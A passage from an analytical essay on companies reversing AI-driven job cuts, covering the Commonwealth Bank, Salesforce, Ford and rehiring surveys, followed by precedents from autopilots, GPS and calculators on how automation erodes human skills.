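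The bank said the technology had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. But union members said calls were rising. Managers were offering overtime and had even put team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

Both could have been right, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by 3,000. But the job cut looks too large even on the bank's own figure. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, enough for nine full-time staff. They would occupy 45 people only if each call took around 50 minutes. The bank may have expected further savings from the bot or from shorter calls, but the fall in calls could hardly justify 45 redundancies by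 itself.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21, 2025, four days before another hearing was due, news broke that the bank had reversed the job cuts. The bank conceded that workloads had increased and that the roles were not redundant, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to staff, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which relays a report in the Australian Financial Review. The bank also told Information Age that its decision to cut the jobs had been an error. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles in the bank or leave.

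The union called the reversal a massive win and naturally emphasises its own part. It does seem to have mattered, because its members had evidence that contradicted management's figures, and the tribunal gave the bank a reason to answer them. There was also political pressure. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* noted that the reversal coincided with a government meeting on economic reform at which unions were pushing for rules on AI. The bank was already paying overtime, so it might have found its own mistake a few months later, although some of the 45 workers would have gone by then.

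This is the easiest kind of return, because the bank had no one to recruit or train. It had to do little more than apologize and accept some embarrassment. The return was also limited, since it covered half of the 90 roles announced in July, and in its account the union does not mention the bank withdrawing the voice bot.

### Salesforce's larger cut

Reversed job cuts are more newsworthy than cuts that stay in place. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, a cut roughly 90 times the size of the one Commonwealth Bank cancelled. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, attributed the reduction to Agentforce, the company's AI agents. He said the agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

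Benioff's account is also an advertisement for Agentforce, which Salesforce sells to other companies. He described the change as "rebalancing headcount", so some of the 4,000 may have moved to other jobs inside the company. Salesforce could move those people back to support far more easily than it could rehire people it had dismissed.

Salesforce's cut to its support staff appears to have lasted about a year so far. AlgeriaTech, a minor news site, reported that Salesforce filed notice of 133 more job cuts on August 7, 2026, mostly in engineering. The site still described support staffing as down by 44%. There is no sign of mass rehiring in support, but AlgeriaTech's article is weak evidence for the current headcount.

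A lasting staff cut does not necessarily mean that Salesforce cannot reverse it, because the company may be satisfied with Agentforce and not want to. Klarna's first year also looked like a success from outside. To judge whether Agentforce is working, outsiders would need to know how Salesforce's customers fared, and ideally how long they now wait to reach one of the 5,000 remaining support staff.

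### What 321 service leaders reported

Most companies have done less than Klarna or Salesforce. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025. Only 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while another 55% said staffing was stable even as they handled more customers. The survey also found that 42% of organisations were hiring specialists such as conversational AI designers.

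The survey counts organisations rather than jobs, and stable staffing with rising volumes can hide hires that companies would once have made.

The same leaders expected larger changes. Over 80% of organisations expected to have fewer agents, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025). Yet Gartner (2026) reports that only 31% had made AI-related layoffs in frontline service or planned any before the end of March 2027. Many of the others probably expect to shrink by not replacing people who resign, as Klarna did, or to make their cuts later.

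Pressure from executives may be a simpler explanation for further automation than slow queues. In the survey, 91 percent of the leaders also said executives were pressing them to adopt AI. A service department under that pressure may automate more however long its queue is, which makes it harder to tell whether earlier delegation caused the later automation.

Unlike these results, Gartner's (2025) figure is a prediction. In June 2025 the company forecast that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. It cited a March poll in which 95% of 163 leaders planned to keep human agents. Leaders who plan to keep some agents could still cut most of them, so the poll offers little support for the forecast. Organisations that abandon a planned cut also have no one to rehire, so even if the forecast comes true, it will not show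 how hard it is to restore staff after a cut.

### Spain's right to speak to a person

From December 28, 2026, a new Spanish law will require many companies to put customers through to a person on request, with fines of up to €1 million (Mora, 2026, *El Gobierno lo hace oficial*). The law covers providers of basic services such as energy, water, passenger transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other companies that have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million.

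The law bans bots only as the sole option, as Infobae's *Ya es oficial* (2026) explains, though some Spanish headlines left out that limit. Companies can still use bots to sort calls and handle simple requests, but customers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any later point in the conversation.

The official text, BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), sets two time limits. A company must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average, and it must connect 95% of callers who ask for a human to one within another three minutes on average. A bot can apparently meet the first limit if callers can explain their problem to it and ask for a person, so only the second limit requires staff.

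The words "on average" may weaken that requirement. If the average covers the fastest 95 of every 100 requests, a company could connect 60 callers after one minute and 35 after six. Their average wait would be 2.8 minutes, which is within the limit, although more than a third of them waited twice as long as the law seems to promise. The other five could wait even longer, but the company is not allowed to cut them off.

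Banks and telephone companies follow their own sector's rules first. The amended rules for finance require a bank to answer calls as quickly as its staff and equipment allow. On its own, this requirement would let a bank lower its own standard by cutting staff. A separate clause requires banks to staff their complaints services adequately, but adequate staffing is much harder to check than a three-minute limit.

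The staffing provisions may be the most important ones for the ratchet. Companies must have enough people to do the job and must train them for their sector, which keeps C(t), the cost of going back, from rising as far as it otherwise might. This also costs money now. DigitalES, an industry association, complained that the three-minute rule would force thousands of companies to run oversized call centres and compared the rule to the standard for emergency calls, according to Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026). The complaint is partly fair, but companies that discover they have automated too much lack this spare human capacity.

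But the law does not set a minimum number of agents. If bots improve and few customers ask for a person, a small team will meet the limit.

There is no evidence of compliance yet because the duties have not begun. In June 2026, El Español's *Es oficial* (2026) explained that some companies were still falling short because they had a year to adapt. That year had not ended when El Derecho updated its guide, *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026), on November 20. The law requires companies to measure their service, pay for outside audits and publish the results, in most cases every year. The first full-year figures should cover 2027 and could show for the first time, across many companies, whether queues for human agents slow down as bots take more of the work.

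Suppliers are selling AI as a way to comply with the law. Recordia (2026), a Spanish vendor, offers AI voice agents that answer calls and software that checks every customer interaction against the law. The law is meant to protect human contact, but it may also lead companies to buy more AI, both to answer within three minutes and to prove that they did.

### Narrower rules in the EU and the United States

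Rights across the European Union cover fewer situations. EU data-protection law lets people demand human intervention when a company makes a fully automated decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. That would usually cover a refused loan but not a question about a late parcel. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have also let consumers ask for a person when the seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot, both before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

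The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Would the next reversal be as easy?

Both companies returned to human agents while it was still cheap to do so, because Commonwealth Bank's staff had not left and Klarna had kept thousands of people answering customers. The first advantage disappears as staff leave. The second lasts only as long as a company keeps a human service or can buy one from an outsourcing firm. Those firms can supply trained agents quickly, but they will shrink too if most of their clients automate. Klarna's 2024 announcement caused shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre operator, to fall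 sharply.

However, agents are easier to replace than senior engineers. A new agent can probably learn the job in weeks or months, so even a company that had dismissed all its agents could rebuild a basic service within a year. The job may be getting harder to learn, since 85% of the leaders in Gartner's survey were giving human agents wider responsibilities as AI took over routine contacts. Agents also learn nothing from a bot that answers customers alone, unlike the software whose suggestions helped support agents stay faster during outages.

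Organised workers are a less dependable safeguard. The Finance Sector Union could challenge 45 announced redundancies before a tribunal. It would have had much less to challenge if the bank had simply left 45 posts empty as people resigned, which seems to be how many service departments expect to shrink. Freelancers who log in from home, like Klarna's new agents, will probably find it harder to organise than people who work together in a call centre. Legal rights such as Spain's could provide some of the same protection without a union, if regulators enforce them.

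Companies also have to notice the failures. At Commonwealth Bank, employees answering the calls could see that management's figures were wrong. If the bank had made the same mistake but discovered it in 2028, after all 45 employees had left, it would have had to recruit and train replacements. At A$15,000 each, an invented figure, that would cost A$675,000, which is trivial for Australia's biggest bank. But the bank would have no overtime bills or team leaders answering phones to show that it needed those people, and the only sign would be that customers had stopped calling.

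## Rehiring after AI job cuts

Commonwealth Bank could cancel its redundancies because the 45 employees had not yet left. An employer that notices its mistake after employees have left has to hire again. Several firms have tried to count how often this happens, and their most quoted figure is about a third. But the Associated Press, in an article carried by Boston 25 News, wrote that the frequency of such reversals is hard to know.

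Rehiring is hard to measure partly because researchers can count different things. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 employers cut ten jobs each because of AI. Later, 32 of them refill two jobs each, and former employees take 30 of those 64 jobs. A researcher could truthfully report that 32% of the employers that cut jobs refilled some of them, or that 3.2% of all employers did. She could also report that employers refilled 6.4% of the jobs they cut, or that 3% of the people who lost their jobs were rehired.

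### Five counts of rehiring

The table combines figures from Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era*, Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) and three other sources. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports on a survey by Careerminds, SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports on a survey by SHL, and Jacobs's *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* uses records held by Visier.

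| Count | Who or what it covers | Percentage of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | Over 2,000 US hiring managers | Those who eliminated posts after adopting AI | About 30% added them back |
| Orgvue | 300 US human-resources managers, September 2025 | Organisations that cut jobs expecting AI to save money | 32% had to rehire |
| Careerminds | 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs, February 2026 | Organisations with AI-led layoffs | 68% had refilled at least a quarter of the roles |
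| SHL | 1,029 employed US adults, June–July 2026 | All US respondents | 19% said AI had replaced them and their employer then asked them back |
| Visier | 2.4 million workers at 142 companies | Everyone laid off, for any reason | 5.3% returned to the same employer |

Press reports give Robert Half's result as both 29% and 32%, and Robert Half's website gives only a rounded figure, three in ten, which fits both. The company is also inconsistent about the base, which is those who eliminated positions in *Navigating the AI era* but employers in *The AI hiring paradox*. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* applies the 32% to all 2,000 managers, but in an interview with WPXI (2026), a Pittsburgh television station, Robert Half executive Dawn Fay applied it to those who had eliminated positions.

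The 32% is more plausibly a share of employers that cut jobs because of AI than of all employers. If 32% of all employers had made such cuts and then restored the jobs, even more must have made the cuts. Yet People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which only 11% of employers adopting AI had reduced their workforce in the previous year, and few of those named AI as a major reason. The 11% might exclude employers that had already refilled the posts, but probably not enough of them to close the gap. If 11% cut jobs and 32% of those rehired, about 3.5% of AI-using employers have reversed a cut.

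Orgvue's press release doesn't give the number of organisations behind its 32% figure. In an earlier Orgvue survey, 39% of business leaders said they had made cuts because of AI. If the share was similar among the 300 managers, the 32% is based on about 117 organisations, and sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from 24% to 40%. Careerminds asked almost the same question five months later and got a result twice as high. Organisations that rehired only one person also count the same in Orgvue's figure as those that rehired many.

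SHL's result is hard to believe. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), 19.1% of American respondents had been through this, as had 24% of those aged 18 to 24 across both countries. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19.1% would be around 30 million. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work and tallies announced job cuts, has counted only 214,218 cuts that employers attributed to AI since 2023. Challenger misses small, unannounced layoffs, but it is unlikely to miss more than 99% of job cuts attributable to AI. Some of SHL's respondents may have counted a lost task or a change of role as being replaced.

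Visier's 5.3% return rate comes from employers' records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation. But the records cover layoffs of every kind, not just AI job cuts. The rate had also been steady for several years before its recent rise, which suggests that most of it is the ordinary rehiring that follows any round of cuts. It also excludes cases where an employer restores a post and hires someone new to fill it.

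Nearly all of these firms profit if employers worry that they have cut too many jobs. Robert Half supplies staff, SHL sells tests for job applicants, and Orgvue and Visier sell workforce planning and analysis software. After giving its three-in-ten figure, Robert Half reports that 89% of hiring managers have found staffing firms effective at solving AI-related hiring problems.

### What Ford lost and how it got it back

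Ford's case is more informative than the surveys. In June 2026 Ford said that it had added 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. It added them "through internal promotions or new talent", according to a company statement reproduced by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Some had worked for Ford before and others came from its suppliers, according to Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026). Many headlines, such as The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), wrongly gave the impression that Ford had dismissed all of them and then called them back. None of these accounts gives a breakdown, and Ford has not said that all 350 had lost their jobs to AI.

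Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. Experienced engineers had left before anyone transferred their knowledge to the new systems. According to The Next Web, Poon was vague about why they left. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried posts since 2020, while its Detroit competitors also shrank, so AI may not have caused the departures, but it may have made Ford think it could manage without those engineers.

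A hypothetical example shows how a company can lose such knowledge without noticing. An engineer knows that a certain hose clip works loose in cold weather because she once spent a winter investigating complaints about it. The written requirement gives only the clip's size and strength. The clip will therefore pass a tool that checks designs against the requirement, and a junior engineer who has never seen it fail will approve it too. After the experienced engineer retires, the company doesn't notice the problem until the new cars have been through a winter or two, and by then it has built several hundred thousand of them.

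Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that organisations spend too little time working out where people add value before they hand work to AI. Many employers seem to learn this only after the cuts. In Careerminds' survey, 32.9% said they had lost critical skills through AI-led layoffs and 28.1% said their remaining staff could not fill the gap, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*.

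Ford's recovery took more than hiring. The veterans run compulsory weekly reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory. They also mentor junior engineers, reprogram the AI tools and rebuild the data those tools use. Separately, Ford set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests.

Ford then rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership. It is unclear how much the veterans contributed, because Ford had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality departments under one manager in 2023. Recalls remain a problem. Ford had issued 51 in 2026 by late June, covering over 11 million vehicles, although its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, says recall costs take time to fall after quality improves.

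Ford had an unusually large G on the re-entry test. If each of the 350 veterans costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), together they cost $70 million. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so the veterans would pay for themselves by preventing 1.5% of that. A publisher whose model writes slightly worse catalogue entries than its former editors did has much less reason to rehire them.

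Ford could also still find the people it needed, partly because its suppliers had kept training engineers, which kept C(t) down for Ford. If the suppliers had stopped ten years earlier, or if most of the former employees had been too old to return, the recovery would have taken far longer.

The case is limited evidence about language models because the hiring began around mid-2023, when those models were new, and the best-described of Ford's tools are cameras that inspect parts on the assembly line. Ford also isn't retreating from AI. Rosenholtz's conclusion that the veterans came back to train their own replacements is speculative, since Ford says they are teaching younger colleagues too. But if the veterans do train the tools using what they know about the hose clip, Ford will need fewer people like them, and rehiring them will have made further delegation easier.

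### Who comes back, and on what terms

Employers that rehire seem to want experience. In Robert Half's survey, 35% of hiring managers said they were putting more emphasis on experienced than on entry-level staff. Senior job postings in the United States have risen 19% since January 2022 while entry-level postings have fallen about 4%, according to a report by Indeed and Glassdoor described in International Business Times Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026). The cuts also seem to fall more heavily on younger workers. Of the employers in the OECD's survey that reported AI-related reductions, nearly half said younger workers had been hit harder, and 9% said older or more experienced workers had.

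A company can therefore rehire experienced staff while the number of juniors it trains keeps falling. Suppose it has 60 experienced employees and 40 juniors. It cuts ten experienced employees and 20 juniors because of AI, regrets it, and hires ten experienced people. Orgvue would count this as a reversal, and Careerminds would record that the company had refilled a third of the roles. The company has 60 experienced employees again but only 20 juniors, so in ten years it will have fewer people to promote.

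A company that hires veterans may feel no urgency about training new workers, because the veterans have solved the immediate problem. Ford made mentoring part of the veterans' job, so hiring them may have improved its training. IBM's promise to triple entry-level hiring addresses this more directly, but such announcements are much rarer than advertisements for senior staff.

The headline figures also don't show whether a restored job went to the same person or stayed in the same country. If a firm dismisses a bookkeeper in Ohio and later hires one in Manila for a third of the pay, Robert Half's survey could count that as a restored role. For the ratchet, it matters only that a person can do the work again, even though the bookkeeper in Ohio did not get the job back.

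Former employees who are asked back have some bargaining power. Across the two countries SHL surveyed, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know how AI would be used in their role. Among Americans, 30% also wanted an apology or some acknowledgement from the leadership. People Matters (2026) reported that only 6.6% of US workers would refuse to return under any circumstances. Reports differ on whether these answers come from all respondents or only from those whose employers had asked them back, and people may demand more in an online survey than they would in a real negotiation.

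If employers do have to meet these demands, higher pay would lower G, but job guarantees could weaken the ratchet. Holtom advises returning workers to ask for a one-year renewable contract with a payment if the employer ends it early. Such a contract makes it more expensive for the employer to hand the same job to AI again.

### Cuts that employers attribute to AI

Meanwhile, employers continue to attribute announced job cuts to AI. Challenger counted 692,510 announced cuts in the United States from January to November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 142,393 of these, or about 21%, to AI, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary. They attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in all of 2025.

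Total cuts fell by 41% over the same eleven months. More than half of that fall came from government, which had made exceptionally deep cuts in 2025, so the fall is weak evidence for or against an effect of AI.

The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness can't have changed that quickly, so a few large announcements probably account for most of the swings. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), November's announcements came largely from consumer-goods makers and insurers, which tied the cuts to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That plan depends partly on what automation will be able to do by then, though some of the automation will be factory machinery, not language models.

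Challenger records the reasons employers give and does not check them. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that talk of AI replacing workers en masse does not match the labour data. In an Orgvue survey, 69% of human-resources leaders said that AI was being used to justify a broader range of changes, and 43% of organisations named economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies. A Gartner study covered by Fortune (2026) found that companies cut jobs whether or not their AI was producing returns.

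Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI without using it to do the work. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the people in them. If a company dismisses 50 marketers to pay for computing power and rehires them after its budget recovers, it has neither delegated their work to a model nor taken it back from one.

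False attribution therefore distorts the count of reversals as much as the count of cuts. A firm that blames AI for layoffs caused by weak sales will hire again when sales improve, and the hiring will look like a failure of AI. Rehiring for reasons like this may be common. When Robert Half asked Canadian hiring managers why they had restored posts cut after adopting AI, 38% said that demand had grown, and the same share said that AI needed more human oversight than expected, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

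Cuts and rehiring can also be undercounted. Challenger's figures omit companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna did. Lucy Beaumont of SHL points out that a company whose shareholders welcomed the cuts has good reason to reverse them quietly.

### Would later models change the result?

Some employers have put people back on work they had given to AI. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026), a review of such cases, argues that early adopters mistook automating tasks for automating whole jobs, and that the cases don't show that AI has failed or that automation is reversing. That fits Klarna and Ford, which both kept their AI. The review's claim that AI continues to drive significant workforce reductions is less convincing, because the doubts about employers' stated reasons apply there too.

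The rehiring surveys also describe decisions that employers based on older models. Orgvue surveyed its respondents in September 2025 about cuts they had already made. An employer that cut its analysts in 2024 and needed them back in 2025 might not need them if it made the same cut with a model from late 2026.

The benefit of better models will depend on why employers rehired. Among US managers whose organisations had rehired, 38% had needed more human oversight than expected and 35% had seen smaller productivity gains than they had hoped for. Both problems should shrink as models make fewer mistakes. The most common reason, which 40% gave, was that AI could not replace institutional knowledge or context. A better model still can't use information about the hose clip that nobody has recorded, although it might be better at finding a pattern in old warranty claims or at producing the right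 questions for the engineer to answer before she retires.

Researchers could return to the employers that rehired and check whether the restored jobs still exist a few years later. All of these surveys would count a company that brings back a team in 2026 and dismisses it again in 2028 as having changed its mind about AI.

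## Autopilots, satellite navigation and calculators as precedents

The employers that rehired after AI job cuts had used language models for only a few years. Autopilots, satellite navigation and calculators took over skilled work decades earlier, so there has been time to see what happened to those skills and whether anyone managed to protect them.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to weaken the skills of the people it still relies on. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial plants, where computers had begun to control processes that operators used to run by hand. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, including the rare emergencies that the designers could not work out how to automate. These are the hardest cases, and operators no longer do the easy work that used to keep them in practice.

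An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time only watching the controls, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She will usually take over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal. If the readings then swing, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction.

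Her knowledge fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people who have never practised won't understand or remember much of it. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never have done. Firms that stop giving routine work to juniors face the same problem.

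Watching the computer is no easier. People cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator is also supposed to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than she does. Anyone who reviews AI-written code faces a version of this problem.

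Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Both cost money, and a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice from real failures. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there.

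Her paper is mainly an argument and contains few measurements. Airline pilots provide some.

### What airline pilots remembered

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. All had learned to fly by hand using just the basic instruments, but only two still practised this even occasionally.

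The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well. On the arrival, with the autopilot and its guidance display off, they strayed from their assigned course on one of 48 occasions and from their assigned speed on seven. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from the course and strayed from the speed four times. The differences were not statistically significant, but a modest loss of skill could easily go undetected in a sample of 16 pilots.

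The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of where they were. A flight computer normally follows the route for them, and none of the 16 ever practised navigating by radio beacon without it. Without the computer, all but one could still tune in to a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended too low. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

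The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three failures.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
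| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. After the first stall warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. That may be right, but poor concentration could also cause errors without any loss of skill. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They also made the test harder in one respect than a real flight by telling the co-pilot not to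 offer advice.

Pilots whose airline training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the failures. Casner and colleagues think this may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, compulsory practice is not enough, because people can rehearse the same exercise for years and still be unprepared for a different one.

### Air France flight 447

The third failure in that experiment resembles the one that preceded the crash of Air France flight 447 on June 1, 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds,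 but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The crash is at most a partial example of deskilling, because the co-pilots had never had a chance to learn some of the skills they lacked. In that respect they belonged to the later generation that Bainbridge had described. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed readings there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

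Better training might not have saved them. The crew received no message that the computers had detected a disagreement between the speed readings. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the warning. Crews in earlier incidents with faulty speed readings had tended to dismiss stall warnings as false.

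The case also suggests that having a regulator is not enough to preserve a skill. The co-pilots' training met the legal requirements. BEA found that French inspectors, who had checked the airline on the ground and in flight, had never noticed the co-pilots' weakness in manual flying. It asked the European regulator to require regular exercises in recognising a stall and recovering from it by hand, including at high altitude.

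The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in January 2013 with a non-binding safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. A binding rule that November gave US airlines until March 2019 to train pilots to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand after losing reliable airspeed readings. Congress had ordered the stall training after a different crash in 2009, near Buffalo, New York. The FAA expected the whole rule to cost the industry roughly $300 million. Europe now requires similar training. Repeating Casner and colleagues' test on pilots trained under these rules would help to show whether the rules work.

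The courts took longer. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The court found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined them €225,000 each, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). A rule that requires every airline to train its pilots does much more to ensure training than a fine of that size 17 years after a crash. Such a fine gives an airline little financial reason to train anyone, though the damage to the two companies' reputations may matter more.

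### Drivers who follow GPS

Nobody requires drivers to practise finding their own way. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. The drivers had to remember which paths led to hidden objects, and later drew a map of one maze from memory.

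Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives noticed fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and drew worse maps (−0.22). Both relationships are weak, and GPS use accounts for about 5% of the differences in map scores. Drivers with more GPS experience took no longer to learn where the objects were.

The researchers retested 13 of the drivers about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had got worse at drawing the map (correlation −0.52) and at one part of the other maze test (−0.68). But with only 13 people, the second correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.10 and −0.91. It also came from the second of two similar trials. The first showed almost no relationship (0.05), and the two together showed a weak one that was not statistically significant. The researchers compared 11 measures with hours of GPS use since the first test, and only three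 gave a significant result.

Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS caused the decline. Their main reason is that people who had used GPS for more hours did not rate their sense of direction any lower, so they were probably not using GPS to compensate for a poor one. This argument would be stronger if the ratings were accurate, but in this study they had no significant relationship with performance in one maze. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the test of spatial memory.

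*How is GPS used?*, a 2024 study, leaves the cause more open. It reviews several studies in which people who depended more on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction and felt more anxious about finding their way. It notes that researchers have proposed two explanations for such links, either that heavy users get too little practice or that people who get lost easily use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot's data partly fit the second explanation, since drivers who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (−0.58).

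The 13 drivers came to rely on GPS in more situations over the three years but did not feel more dependent on it. Nobody asked them to give it up, so the study can't show whether their spatial memory would recover. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some heavy users to drive without GPS for several months and then test them again.

### The sextant and the jammed signal

In 1998 the US Naval Academy announced that it would drop its course on celestial navigation, the use of a sextant to find a ship's position from the sun and stars. It resumed teaching the subject in the 2015–16 academic year because of concern that an enemy could interfere with GPS.

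The US Naval Academy successfully resumed teaching celestial navigation after 17 years. This was probably easy because the method had not changed and other people still knew it. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam. But a newly trained officer who has passed a basic course will not be as good as one who used to take sightings every night at sea, and the officers trained in the intervening years did not learn the skill at the Naval Academy at all.

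If the Navy had been the only organisation that taught celestial navigation, C(t) would have been much higher. A company that wants to restore a skill specific to its own products or computer systems may be in that position, because no one else teaches it.

Interference with satellite signals now affects civilian as well as military users. In April 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, in Estonia, because GPS interference had prevented two of its aircraft from landing. Most airports have approaches that work without GPS, but Tartu's depended on it. The airline resumed flights about a month later, after the airport introduced an approach that did not use GPS. Finnair's pilots presumably already knew how to fly such an approach, but Tartu had lacked the procedure and ground equipment for it.

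Governments have started to spend more on backups of this kind. Britain switched off its old long-range radio navigation system, Loran, at the end of 2015, five years after the United States shut down its own. Britain has since committed money to a modern version, eLoran, which is much harder to jam than GPS. The FAA has been closing some of its radio beacons but keeping a minimum network so that aircraft can still reach an airport if GPS fails.

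Most of this money pays for a second machine rather than human skill. That may be enough if the second machine does the same job as the first, but navigating by radio beacons requires more of the pilot than using a flight computer does. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, nearly all the pilots could use the beacons, but most still made mistakes later in the approach. Keeping the beacons without keeping pilots in practice would preserve only part of the backup. A firm that keeps its old procedures but has nobody who has ever followed them would have a similar problem.

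### Calculators and the tests without them

Research on calculators gives the most reassuring results. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 research reports on school pupils. In most grades, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. In fourth grade, however, when American children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hinder average pupils' basic skills.

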